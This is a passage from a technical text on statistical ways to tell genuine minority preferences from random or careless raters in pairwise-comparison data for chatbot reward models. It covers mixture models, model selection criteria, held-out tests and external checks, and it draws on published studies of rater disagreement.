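Real dissenters sometimes change their answers, but this has little effect on the classification here. If the rater had reversed two close pairs the second time, choosing D over B and C over A, the posterior probability of the noise class would still be only 0.008.

Identifying individual clickers is harder. Suppose 100 raters in these proportions each give 12 answers, and the analyst knows the true scores and shares and assigns each rater to the most likely class. On average, about seven of the ten clickers go to the noise class, along with one dissenter and one majority rater. The other three clickers resemble one of the groups by chance and are assigned to it. The estimated size of the noise class can be nearly right even when some of its members don't belong there. This matters if the analyst plans to withhold their pay or delete their accounts.

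### The WAND model

With EM, the analyst must fix the number of classes. Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2018), in *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND*, let the data inform that number too. WAND stands for "weighted adapted nested Dirichlet", and its classes are Plackett-Luce models.

Each ranking in WAND has a binary reliability indicator. If it is 1, the ranking follows the scores of the rater's class. If it is 0, the ranking is uninformative, and all orders are equally likely. In the thesis behind the paper, *Bayesian Modelling and Analysis of Ranked Data*, Johnson (2019) explains that he rejected values in between because, as with β, shrinking all the scores can be offset by raising every rater's reliability. One rater's value would therefore have no fixed meaning. However, the binary indicator has no intermediate value for a rater who reads only half the questions.

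For every rater, the analyst chooses a prior probability p that the indicator is 1. In the mixture above, EM instead estimates the share of noise from the data.

A Dirichlet process prior assigns raters to classes as if they joined one at a time. With i − 1 raters already placed, the next one joins a class of size s with probability s/(α + i − 1) and starts a new class with probability α/(α + i − 1), so a larger α means more classes. The model combines these prior probabilities with how well each class fits the rater's ranking.

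Johnson and colleagues fit the model with a Gibbs sampler, which redraws each unknown quantity in turn while holding the others fixed. Leaving out some auxiliary variables, each round has four steps:

1. Draw a class for every rater. The odds depend on each class's size and fit, and the options include new classes with scores drawn from the prior.
2. Within each class, draw which items are tied, using a second layer of Dirichlet processes, and then a score for each group of tied items.
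3. Draw every rater's indicator. A value of 1 is more likely when p is high and when the class's scores fit the ranking better than chance.
4. Draw α and the corresponding parameters for the groups of items.

After many rounds, the share of draws that place two raters in the same class estimates the probability that they belong together. Johnson and colleagues prefer these pairwise probabilities to a single best assignment of all the raters. In one of their analyses, the most probable assignment appeared in only 60 of 10,000 draws.

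### Too many classes or too few

Johnson tested what the indicator adds by simulating 50 rankings of 20 items, 40 from one Plackett-Luce model and 10 in random order. Without the indicator, the most probable number of classes was six, because the random rankings had nothing in common and were spread over several spurious classes. The probability of two classes, as there would be if the random rankings formed their own class, was only 0.01. With the indicator, a single class had a probability of 0.86 when p was 0.5 for every rater, and 0.75 when p was 0.8.

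Random rankings also distort the scores if the model has no way to discount them. In a single-class Plackett-Luce fit, adding the ten random rankings reduced the top item's estimated strength, e^u, from 25.8 to 11.4 times that of the bottom item. The true ratio was 20. The mixture with the indicator and p = 0.5 gave an estimated ratio of 26.3, close to the estimate from the 40 good rankings alone.

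The indicator can also hide a real group. In another simulation, 40 raters belonged to three classes of 24, 12 and 4. Raters in the smallest class had real but weak preferences. They ranked 16 of the 20 items equally and would choose one of their three favourites over one of those 16 about 71% of the time. The fitted model labelled all four of these raters uninformative and assigned a probability of 0.68 to two classes and 0.25 to three, the correct number. Johnson and colleagues warn that WAND tends to label raters uninformative rather than add a new class, so its count of classes may be too low.

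The prior explains much of this preference. Before seeing any rankings, the model treats all items alike, so a new class is equally likely to produce any order. A ranking that is alone in its class therefore has probability 1/m!, the same as under random ranking, and only the prior separates the two explanations. In a panel of 50 with α = 1 and p = 0.5, the prior probability is 0.5 for an uninformative rater and 0.5 × 1/50, or 0.01, for an informative rater in a new class, so the odds are 50 to 1 against the new class. With p = 0.9 they fall to less than 6 to 1. With p = 1 the model has no noise option, which is why the random rankings spread into new classes. A second rater with a similar ranking makes a new class more plausible, but if preferences are weak, it takes many such raters.

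Pairwise comparisons can help identify raters who answer at random, because random answers usually contradict each other. A ranking is always consistent, however carelessly someone produced it. If a random clicker judges each of the six pairs among four items twice, the 12 answers fit a single ranking 24 times in 4,096, or about 0.6% of the time. Consistent comparisons from one rater can therefore be evidence of real preferences, even when nobody else shares them.

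The results are most sensitive to p when the analyst trusts the raters too much. In a third simulation, with 40 good rankings and 10 random ones, the correct single class had a probability of 0.89 with p = 0.5 but only 0.16 with p = 0.9. With p = 0.9, a cut-off of 0.5 could also have misclassified some of the random raters as informative. Johnson recommends a fairly conservative p for this reason. But a low p makes it easier to dismiss a small minority, so no single value protects against both errors. An analyst can at least fit the model with several values of p and see which raters' classifications change.

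### Psychologists and basketball fans

In 1968, 39 psychologists at the University of Nijmegen ranked nine fields of psychology by how appropriate each was to their own work. The rankings are known as Roskam's data, after the researcher who collected them. Johnson and colleagues set p to 0.75 and found a probability of 0.43 for two classes, 0.33 for three classes and almost zero for one class. With two classes, one class put experimental and mathematical psychology first and cultural psychology last. The other put social, educational and clinical psychology first and physiological psychology last.

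The paper describes the two groups' preferences as almost opposite, and their average rankings have a rank correlation of about −0.5. A model with a single list of scores and signed reliabilities could easily have made one group look adversarial. That interpretation would make no sense here, because the psychologists were ranking fields by relevance to their own work.

When Johnson changed p to 0.65 or 0.85, two was still the most probable number of classes, and membership changed little. The probabilities that individual raters were informative changed more. At all three settings, the same eight psychologists had posterior probabilities of being informative that were below the prior. Their preferences differed slightly from those of the rest of their group, so a low probability may mean only that a rater is unusual.

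The second dataset has 34 rankings of the 30 National Basketball Association teams in the 2011–12 season. Six came from professional sources and covered every team. The other 28 came from amateurs, who listed only their top eight and described themselves as anything from avid fans to people who never watched. Johnson and colleagues set p based on the type of source and these self-descriptions, from 0.9 for the professionals down to 0.1 for the uninterested amateurs.

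The probability that there were two classes was 0.80. One class contained all six professional rankings, five of the six avid fans and one other fan. The other contained mostly casual viewers, including all seven who watched only occasionally, and three of the nine people with no interest in basketball. Seven raters looked uninformative, six of whom had no interest in basketball. Another fan could have belonged to either class. Setting p to 0.5 for everyone changed the individual probabilities but left the classes mostly the same.

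Both classes ranked the Miami Heat first. The better-informed class put the Oklahoma City Thunder second, but the casual viewers put them eleventh and preferred the Los Angeles Lakers and Boston Celtics, two of the most famous teams in the sport. The casual viewers may have been ranking the teams by fame. If so, their answers are coherent and don't belong in the noise class, but an analyst who wants to know which teams were strongest should still give those answers little weight.

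### Bad answers with structure

A uniform class describes only one kind of bad rater. Whether it fits someone who always picks the item on the left depends on the interface. If each pair appears twice with the sides swapped, this rater chooses each item once, which in the running example gives a posterior of 0.88 for noise. But if the item earlier in the alphabet is always on the left, the same habit produces a perfect A, B, C, D ranking and a posterior above 0.999 for the majority. If the screen order is fixed but matches neither group's preferences, enough raters with this habit would look like a third class. An analyst who records the sides can add a class whose only parameter is the chance of picking the left item.

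Copied answers cause a different problem because the mixture assumes that raters answer independently once their class is known. It therefore treats five copies of one answer sheet as five people who independently agree. Even if the original answers were random, the copies can support a new class with widely spaced scores. Comparing the raw answer sheets is a better way to detect copying than checking the model's fit. In the example, two genuine dissenters would give the same 12 answers about 1.6% of the time, and five would do so about four times in a million.

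Attackers can also agree on a ranking, as some of Datar and colleagues' simulated attackers did, and a noise class would not absorb their votes. A noise class may even favour attackers over a sincere minority. Johnson's four raters with weak preferences were labelled as noise, but four attackers who submitted identical rankings would probably get their own class.

### Small groups among many outliers

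To cover structured attacks, the analyst can replace the uniform class with an arbitrary corruption distribution Q. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024) study this combination in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*. Their data are vectors of numbers from the distribution

w₁D₁ + … + wₖDₖ + εQ

where the D's are the real groups, and the aim is to estimate the mean of each one. This is a latent-class model and a contamination model at once.

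When the share of outliers, ε, is well below the share of the smallest group, existing methods of robust mixture learning can return exactly k estimates, one per group. Once there are as many outliers as members of a real group, the outliers can form a fake group that looks real. Suppose a majority makes up 75% of the data, a minority 5% and outliers 20%. An adversary can divide the outliers into four fake groups of 5%, each with the same shape as the minority but a different centre. The minority is then indistinguishable from the four fake groups, so a method must return all six centres to be sure of including the minority's. In general, the list needs at least k + ε/w entries, where w is the share of the smallest group.

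List-decodable estimation, the approach behind Diakonikolas and colleagues' clustering algorithm, accepts a longer list. But it treats everybody outside one group as an outlier, so the outlier share for the minority in the example would be 95% instead of 20%. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid this by first splitting the data.

The algorithm starts with a long list of rough candidate centres and draws two balls around each, one three times as wide as the other. If the larger ball holds at most twice as many points as the smaller one, the points probably form a distinct cluster. The algorithm then saves the larger ball's points for separate analysis and removes the smaller ball's points from the data. The share of each saved set that belongs to a real group is unknown, so the algorithm tries a range of values and keeps only the centres that have enough points nearby.

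For well-separated Gaussian groups, the error for a group of share w is then of order √log((w + ε)/w), so it depends on the ratio of outliers to members of that group. Ignoring constant factors, the error for the 5% minority is √log 5, or 1.3, compared with √log 20, or 1.7, for the earlier approach. Dmitriev and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without a much longer list. In simulations with seven groups, the smallest with a 2% share, and 12% outliers, their algorithm clearly beat the earlier list-decoding method and did at least as well as standard clustering methods.

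The analyst has to choose the smallest group share worth detecting but doesn't need to know ε. The number of spurious candidates grows in proportion to ε divided by this minimum share, so lowering the minimum from 5% to 1% allows about five times as many.

These theorems concern the means of real-valued vectors, not comparison data, and they require the groups to be far apart relative to the spread within each. An analyst could turn each rater in the example into a vector of six numbers, one for each pair. If the noise in each number is scaled to a standard deviation of at most one, the two groups' centres are about 3.2 apart. The theorem requires a gap of √log(1/w), where w is the chosen minimum share, times a constant that the paper doesn't specify, so it is unclear whether 3.2 is enough. Raters of chatbot answers also seldom judge the same pairs, so most of each vector would be empty.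 Dmitriev and colleagues cite other work that applies list decoding to crowdsourcing, but their guarantees do not extend to it.

The lower bound on the list's length probably does carry over, because its proof requires only that outliers can copy a real group's distribution. A coordinated group of raters can do that by inventing a list of scores and answering from it with the usual amount of random error. If they are at least as numerous as the sincere dissenters, even a perfect fit will return both groups as classes, and the analyst will need information beyond their answers to tell which group is sincere.

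## Comparing the fitted models

A model with more free parameters nearly always fits the same comparisons better, even when the extra parameters fit only noise, so an analyst can't just pick the model with the highest likelihood. The usual methods correct for this in different ways and are designed for different questions, so they can rank the same fits differently.

### Five candidates

With four items, a list of scores has three free parameters. A model with K preference classes has 3K free scores and K − 1 free shares, or 4K − 1 parameters. A noise class adds one more, its share, for a total of 4K. A model with one list of scores and a reliability for each of 100 raters has 3 + 100 − 1 = 102 parameters, where one is subtracted because the overall scale is arbitrary.

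The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for each parameter according to the sample size n:

BIC score = log-likelihood − (number of parameters / 2) × ln n

The model with the highest score is preferred. Many programs multiply the score by −2, so the lowest value is best. The score approximates how probable the data are under a model, averaged over a vague prior for its parameters.

It isn't obvious whether n should be the number of raters or the number of comparisons. Counting raters has the advantage that they are independent of one another, while answers from the same rater are not. But every comparison helps to estimate the scores. The table shows both choices for the running example of 70 majority raters and 30 dissenters, with 12 answers each. The log-likelihoods are approximate averages at each model's best parameter values.

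| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC score, n = 100 raters | BIC score, n = 1,200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 3 | −673 | −680 | −683 |
| One class plus noise | 4 | −667 | −676 | −681 |
| One class with reliabilities | 102 | −623 | −858 | −985 |
| Two classes | 7 | −589 | −605 | −614 |
| Two classes plus noise | 8 | −589 | −607 | −617 |

Two classes win easily under either n. Adding a noise class to them gains nothing, because this panel has no random clickers.

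A real fit would also gain roughly half a unit of log-likelihood per parameter by fitting chance variation. The reliability model would gain about 50 units, which could give it the highest raw likelihood of the five models. BIC still rejects it, though the comparison is harsh. A fairer comparison would treat the reliabilities as draws from a distribution with one or two parameters, and the model's BIC score should then be close to that of the model with one class plus noise.

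### How small a minority BIC can detect

The most important comparison is between the model with one preference class plus a noise class and the model with two preference classes. The second model has three more parameters, so to be preferred, its log-likelihood must be higher by 1.5 × ln 100 = 6.9 units if n is the number of raters, or 1.5 × ln 1,200 = 10.6 if n is the number of comparisons.

How much can one dissenter contribute? A noise class gives every answer a log-probability of −ln 2. The dissenter's own scores improve on this by an average of 0.11 units when two items are one point apart, 0.33 when they are two apart and 0.50 when they are three apart. The six pairs include three gaps of one point, two of two points and one of three points. Two answers on each pair therefore add

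2 × (3 × 0.11 + 2 × 0.33 + 0.50) = 3.0 units

This is an upper limit on the average gain per dissenter, because some dissenters' answers also fit the majority's scores fairly well. With thirty dissenters, the limit is 89 units and the actual gain is about 78. BIC therefore can't be expected to favour a second class with fewer than three dissenters, or four if n is the number of comparisons. A smaller minority will usually end up in the noise class, even if its members have firm and identical preferences.

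Sparse data make this much worse. With two answers per rater, on two randomly chosen pairs, the ceiling falls to 0.5 units per dissenter. Even if the gain reached that ceiling, BIC would need at least 14 dissenters among 100 raters. The actual gain is far lower, because two answers give little information about a rater's class. With all 30 dissenters, two classes beat a single class by only about 3 units in total, compared with 84 units when everyone gives 12 answers. BIC would therefore choose a single class or a noise class and miss the dissenters. With the same 70–30 split, BIC would need roughly 400 raters before it usually preferred two classes to one.

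With only two answers per rater, an analyst may select one class simply because there are too few answers from each person to distinguish more. To check for this, the analyst can simulate a panel with a known minority, using the real number of raters and answers, and see whether the selection criterion detects the minority.

### Whether the classes are distinct

BIC measures how well a mixture describes the answers. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) also penalizes uncertainty about which class each rater belongs to. If qₖ is a rater's posterior probability of belonging to class k, a common version subtracts −Σ qₖ ln qₖ for each rater. This penalty is zero for a rater whose class is certain and 0.69 for a rater whose probability is split evenly between two classes.

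For the two-class fit in the table, the penalty totals about 6 units over the whole panel, so the two-class model still scores better. The penalty for the model with one class plus noise is about 18 units, because very inconsistent majority raters look like raters who click at random.

With two answers per rater, an analyst using ICL would never choose the two-class model, however many raters took part, because the penalty for uncertain membership is about 0.4 units per rater and the second class adds only 0.03 units per rater to the likelihood. ICL is reasonable for sorting raters into groups. It is the wrong criterion if the analyst only wants to know whether a second set of preferences exists and what it looks like, since the analyst can learn that from a large panel without learning which raters hold those preferences.

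### Likelihood-ratio tests

A likelihood-ratio test checks whether chance alone could explain an improvement in fit. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the larger model and the smaller one. In ordinary problems, if the smaller model is true, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter.

That rule does not hold when comparing one class with two. The two-class model reduces to a single class if the second class has a share of zero, whatever its scores, or if both classes have the same scores, whatever their shares. The chi-squared result assumes that the true model is a single point inside the parameter space. Mollica and Tardella also note that these regularity conditions fail for finite mixtures, and they call for more theory to determine which selection criterion is best.

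The parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-squared distribution with simulation. The analyst fits the one-class model and uses it to generate several hundred artificial panels in which the same raters answer the same pairs. Fitting both models to each artificial panel shows how large the statistic gets when only one class exists. If the real statistic is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the analyst rejects the one-class model at the 5% level. The fits to artificial panels need as many random starts as the fit to the real data. With fewer, EM will miss the best two-class fit more often in the simulations, and the test will reject too easily.

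Testing a noise class against a free second class is less troublesome. A noise class is a preference class with equal scores, so if it has a substantial share, the smaller model fixes three well-defined parameters. In a large panel of linked comparisons, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom should then be roughly right. Its 5% cut-off corresponds to a log-likelihood gain of 3.9, whereas BIC requires 6.9. If the gain falls between these values, the test rejects the hypothesis that the dissenters click at random, but BIC still favors the noise class.

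### A prior on the number of classes

A Bayesian analyst can treat the number of classes, K, as unknown and compute a posterior probability for each value. Pearce and Erosheva do this in *Modeling Preferences* (2023) for data that combine rankings with ratings. Each class has its own list of item qualities and a number θ that measures how closely its members' rankings follow those qualities. K − 1 has a Poisson prior with mean λ, so the prior mean of K is λ + 1.

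In one example, Pearce and Erosheva analyse a panel of 17 reviewers who rated 25 grant proposals and ranked their top six. With λ = 1, the posterior strongly favoured two classes, one with 16 reviewers and the other essentially just reviewer 8. They call this reviewer an "outlier" and suggest that the funder look into why the preferences were so unusual before deciding whether to use the larger class alone. Reviewer 8 was one of two whose rankings were highly inconsistent with their own ratings. This could be a sign of carelessness, though only one of the 17 was fully consistent. Because reviewer 8 is essentially alone in the class, no other member's answers can confirm the pattern.

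Pearce and Erosheva's other example covers 5,000 Japanese adults who ranked ten kinds of sushi. With λ = 7, the posterior favoured eight classes. The two largest showed the strongest agreement, with θ of 10.7 and 15.1. The smallest, with 5% of respondents, liked egg, shrimp and cucumber roll and had a θ of 2.8. If two kinds of sushi are a tenth of the quality scale apart, a member of the class with θ = 15.1 prefers the better one 82% of the time, and a member of the smallest class does so 57% of the time. They describe the smaller classes as present but less well defined. Their model has no noise class, so some respondents in these classes may have ranked carelessly.

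In both examples, the number of classes found equals the number expected under the prior: two with λ = 1 and eight with λ = 7. This may be a coincidence, especially with 5,000 respondents, but Pearce and Erosheva warn that settings like λ can be highly influential. Refitting with several values of λ would show how much the result depends on the prior.

A larger problem, raised by the Irish data, is that extra classes can make up for errors in each class's formula. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) presents a method that in theory finds the true number of classes, given enough data and the right formula, but warns that the posterior is sensitive to errors in the formula. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the formula is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of classes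 goes to zero as the data grow. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), this proof covers location-scale families, which include the Gaussian, and extends to other distributions under an additional assumption.

Those are not Plackett-Luce models, and a fixed set of items allows only finitely many different answer sheets, which probably limits how much the number of classes can grow. But real raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. This mismatch produces extra classes, and collecting more answers won't remove them.

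### How much published analyses disagree

Mollica and Tardella compared several criteria on the same Plackett-Luce fits. Besides BIC, they used the deviance information criterion (DIC), which estimates the effective number of parameters from the posterior distribution, and the Bayesian predictive information criterion (BPIC), which doubles DIC's penalty.

The first test used simulated panels of 1,000 rankings of six items, with between one and four equally large classes. With up to three classes, BIC found the right number at least 92% of the time. With four classes and mostly complete rankings, BIC was right in 66% of panels and chose too few classes in the rest, while the best version of DIC was right in 81%. When 70% of the rankings were partial, these figures fell to 55% for BIC and 72% for DIC. The simulated rankings followed the Plackett-Luce formula exactly, so this test favours criteria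 that tend to select more classes and doesn't show how often they would select spurious classes in real data.

The criteria also gave different results for 435 car buyers who ranked six features. One class had the best BIC, while two classes had the best DIC and BPIC. In the two-class fit, 71% of buyers cared most about exterior and interior design and 29% cared most about price. The reported BIC values imply that the second class raised the log-likelihood by about 16 units, just short of the 18 needed to offset the penalty for six extra parameters with 435 raters. The group of about 125 buyers who cared most about price was therefore slightly too small to justify a second class under BIC, because their preferences overlapped with those of other buyers and each of them gave only one ranking. How large a minority must be to be detected depends on how different and how consistent its members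 are.

The results were furthest apart for the 1980 election of the American Psychological Association, in which 15,449 voters ranked up to five candidates:

| Method | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| BIC | 5 |
| Preferred versions of DIC and BPIC | 10 |
| Separate fits for ballots with one, two, three and four ranked candidates | 13 in total |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 86 |

Earlier analyses of only the complete ballots had found either three groups or ten, with four almost as good as ten. With only five candidates, so many classes may also not be identifiable. All these analyses found that one class is too few, and that conclusion is much safer than any particular count.

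A small class can be hard to interpret even when it is unambiguous. In *MSmix*, Crispino, Mollica and Modugno (2024) fitted Mallows mixtures to 99 Italian startups' rankings of seven features that help a company benefit from shocks. BIC was only 0.7 units better for three classes than for four, on the scale used here. The smallest class had eight startups, which agreed with one another slightly more than those in the largest class did, so it doesn't look like noise.

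The consensus ranking of the class of eight startups is the largest class's ranking reversed, apart from two swaps of neighbouring features. These startups may have unusual views about resilience, or they may have given 7 to the most important feature when the survey used 1. BIC can show that the eight raters share a pattern, but not which explanation is right.

### Checking a fit against simulated data

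All the criteria so far rank the models, so one will come first even if every candidate fits badly. A posterior predictive check tests one model on its own. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates new answers from them, and compares these with the real answers on a chosen statistic. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the simulated data deviate from the model's predictions at least as much as the real data do. Values near 0.5 indicate a good fit, and very small values a bad one.

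Whether a model appears to fit can depend on the statistic used to check it. Mollica and Tardella checked how often each item came first and how often each item beat each other item. For the car buyers, a one-class model passed the pairwise check (p = 0.25) but failed the first-choice check (p < 0.0001). A two-class model passed both, though the p-value for first choices was only 0.08. The pairwise check alone would have given no reason to add a second class.

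For the election data, the ten-class model passed both checks on the full set of ballots. It failed badly when the checks were applied separately to voters who ranked one, two, three or four candidates, so Mollica and Tardella fitted each group separately. This changed the number of classes and also what they looked like. In the joint fit, two classes with a combined share of 16% put candidate B first, but no class in the separate fits did. Some of the apparent voting blocs may have come from combining ballots of different lengths.

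Johnson and colleagues check individual raters instead. For each rater, they compute the model's probability for every possible ranking, then find the proportion of rankings that are no more probable than the one the rater gave. A very low proportion means that the rater's ranking is among the least probable, even given their likely class and reliability. Unlike posterior class probabilities, this check can identify a rater who doesn't fit any class.

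In the running example, one could distinguish a minority from noise by counting the raters who choose both B over A and D over C. A fitted noise class predicts fewer of these raters than the data contain.

### Holding out raters or answers

Counting parameters makes little sense for a reward model with billions of them. Developers usually test such a model's predictions on held-out data. When comparisons are linked by rater, they can hold out whole raters to test predictions for new raters, or hold out some answers from raters who remain in the training data to test predictions for those same raters.

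Holding out whole raters tests how well the model describes the population, including raters outside the training data. The analyst should score each held-out rater's answers jointly. In the example, the two-class model's joint log-likelihood is 0.07 higher per answer than the single-class model's. The advantage shrinks to 0.004 if the analyst scores each answer separately, because without the rater's other answers, a mixture can only predict the pooled win rates, which a single class nearly matches. A standard test set of anonymous comparisons can therefore make a real second class look useless.

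Holding out answers from known raters tests whether dissent is predictable. Suppose the analyst removes both answers on one pair from each rater, varying the pair, and fits the models to each rater's other ten answers. The two-class model should predict about 80% of the dissenters' missing answers correctly. A single class gets about 49% right, and a noise class or a reliability near zero can do no better than chance. With 60 held-out answers from the thirty dissenters, a gap this large is more than four standard errors.

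For this test to work, the analyst must hold out both of a rater's answers on a pair. Otherwise a model could succeed just by repeating what the rater said about that pair before. The analyst should also identify the dissenters using only the training answers, because choosing them by their held-out answers would guarantee that the majority's scores predict those answers badly. The dissenters' results should be in a separate column, since the improvement over the whole panel is only from about 72% to a little over 80%.

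If raters' held-out answers are predictable, the raters were not clicking at random, but they may have misunderstood the task or shared a rule such as always choosing the longer answer. Repeating questions and asking raters for their reasons can help check for these possibilities.

### When one Bradley-Terry model fails

Some analysts start by testing whether a single Bradley-Terry model fits. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops such a test for pooled win rates. It treats the comparisons as a random walk that tends to move from losing items to winning ones. The long-run share of time spent at each item gives its strength, and the test measures how far the observed win rates are from those that the strengths imply. To set the cut-off, the analyst can simulate data from Bradley-Terry models with the same number of comparisons, or reshuffle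 the real data in ways that would leave it equally likely if a Bradley-Terry model were true, for instance by reversing a loop of wins.

When all pairs are compared, the smallest average departure that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k the number of comparisons per pair. With many items, a few comparisons per pair can be enough.

Makur and Singh applied the test to sports results, which have no raters and so no rater classes. For eight cricket teams from 1999 to 2017, the test rejected the model over most time spans, partly because teams do better at home. For fifteen American football teams, the model fitted a few recent seasons much better but failed over longer periods, probably because the teams' strengths changed. Similarly, in comparison data, raters may favour the answer on the left, and their standards may drift over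 a long project. Either can cause the test to reject the model even when all raters have the same preferences.

Random clickers can also cause a departure from the Bradley-Terry model. If 30% of the example's raters clicked at random and the rest followed the majority's scores, the log-odds would be 0.67 for both A over B and B over C. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for A over C would be the sum, 1.34, but here they would be 1.19.

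Another possible cause is intransitive preference. Suppose three equally sized classes each give their first, second and third choices scores of 1, 0 and −1, with one class ranking the items A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 53% of the time. A single population in which every rater has the same slight circular preference would produce the same win rates. Telling the two apart requires linking each rater's answers, because a rater's choice between A and B helps predict their choice between B and C in the mixture but not in the uniform population.

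A good fit doesn't rule out classes either, since two equal groups with exactly opposite scores would pass the test. In the running example, the two-class model beats the one-class model by 84 units, and pooled win rates account for only about 5 of them. The other 79 come from relationships among each rater's own answers, which a test on pooled data doesn't use.

### What each pattern of results supports

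| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No richer model beats one class, and each rater gave many answers | Shared preferences with ordinary wavering |
| No richer model beats one class, but each rater gave only one or two answers | Very little, since a large minority could be hidden |
| A noise class helps, and a second preference class adds nothing on BIC or on held-out answers | Random clicking, indifference, or a minority too small or weak to detect |
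| Reliabilities vary, and one list of scores predicts the held-out answers of all but the least reliable raters | Differences in care or expertise |
| A second class beats noise and predicts dissenters' held-out answers | A shared pattern, which could be a preference, a misunderstanding, a habit or coordination |
| The second class's scores are a multiple of the first's | Differences in care, not two opinions |
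| The second class's scores are the first's with the signs reversed | Opposed preferences or a reversed response scale |
| Criteria disagree on K, and the extra classes are small or change between fits | More than one class at most, with no firm count |
| A single Bradley-Terry model fails, but a rater's answers on one pair don't help predict those on another | Intransitive preferences, position effects or drift, not classes |
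| A model passes checks on the whole panel but fails on subgroups | Differences tied to who answered or how they answered, which the model leaves out |

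## Evidence from outside the fitted model

Even if a second class fits best and predicts held-out answers, the analyst still doesn't know why the thirty dissenters in the four-item example share a pattern. They may sincerely prefer B and D, they may have misread the instructions, they may be saving time with a shortcut such as picking the longer text, or the maker of B may be paying them.

Evidence from outside the fit can help separate these explanations. The table gives the likely result of each check.

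| Check | Sincere preferences | Misread instructions | Shortcut | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample of raters | Class returns | Class returns unless the instructions change | Class returns | Class vanishes if the new raters come from elsewhere |
| Same questions weeks later | Mostly the same answers | Mostly the same answers | Mostly the same answers | Same answers while the payments last |
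| Stated reasons | Fit the items and the task | Fit the items but a different task | Vague or repetitive | Plausible or copied |
| Rater background | Often predicts membership | Predicts membership if, say, a language barrier caused the misreading | Usually no link | Accounts that signed up together |
| Response time and position | Normal | Normal | Fast, sometimes one-sided | Either |

### New raters, repeat sessions and logs

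The analyst can look for the class in a fresh sample by recruiting another hundred raters, keeping both lists of scores fixed and re-estimating only the shares. If the minority makes up 30% of the population, its share of the new panel should fall between roughly 20% and 40%. A share near zero would suggest that the first panel was unusual, perhaps because the thirty minority raters knew one another. An exact repeat of the study also repeats its mistakes, so it helps to change one thing at a time. If the class still appears with a different recruiter but disappears when the analyst rewrites the instructions, the old instructions probably produced it.

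Asking the original thirty again after a few weeks tests whether class membership is stable. Nearly all real dissenters should be assigned to the same class again. A random clicker who was assigned to it by chance has at most about a three in ten chance of returning to it. Someone who misread the instructions will probably misread them again, so the retest can't reliably distinguish misreading from real dissent.

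A link between class membership and raters' backgrounds can make a class more credible. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of feedback on chatbot answers in Malaysia, cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians. Respondents split almost evenly on ethnic-based privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples), with 49% in favour and 48% preferring equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Random answers could explain the even split but not the difference between the groups. Such links aren't conclusive, because a rater's first language may also predict who misreads the instructions. The lack of a link also proves little, because standard demographic questions miss much of what shapes people's tastes in chatbot answers.

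The logs often contain signs of carelessness. Two 300-word answers take more than two minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a choice made after five seconds probably has little to do with their content. If the interface randomises the sides, a rater who ignores position will choose the same side in 12 comparisons out of 12 only about once in 2,000 cases. If the second class shrinks when the analyst refits the model without the fastest choices, haste probably produced it. A slow choice doesn't prove that the rater was paying attention, since they may have left the page open and done something else.

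### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Earlier releases had merged these judgments, so the researchers obtained the individual ones. They classed 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 as contested, meaning that raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

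From 100 random contested pairs in each dataset, they developed ten categories in four groups. The table shows how often each cause appeared.

| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
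| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Multiplying the share of pairs that are contested by the share of contested pairs that involve errors shows that 5% to 6% of all pairs in each dataset are contested and involve errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation errors.

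That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The error category covers mistakes in the chatbot's answer that some raters missed or thought unimportant, so it doesn't measure how many raters were careless. No category covers clicking without reading. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, so length could look like the cause even if a rater had clicked at random and happened to choose the longer answer. When three of the researchers independently coded another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (Cohen's κ of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The study still provides good evidence that careful people could disagree about most contested pairs. To find classes, an analyst would also have to check whether the same raters consistently prefer the shorter answer.

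Standard reward models' scores reflect these disagreements only weakly. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 using the raters' combined judgments. On held-out pairs, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 where raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they disagreed, and 0.86 where most called a tie. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others the opposite.

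Another test measured how well a small gap between two answers' scores identifies contested pairs, using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when training included every rater's label. Models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer did better, reaching 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models can identify pairs that divide raters, but not whether the cause is taste or carelessness.

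A language model acting as judge cannot settle the question either. One such judge named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed.

### Asking for reasons

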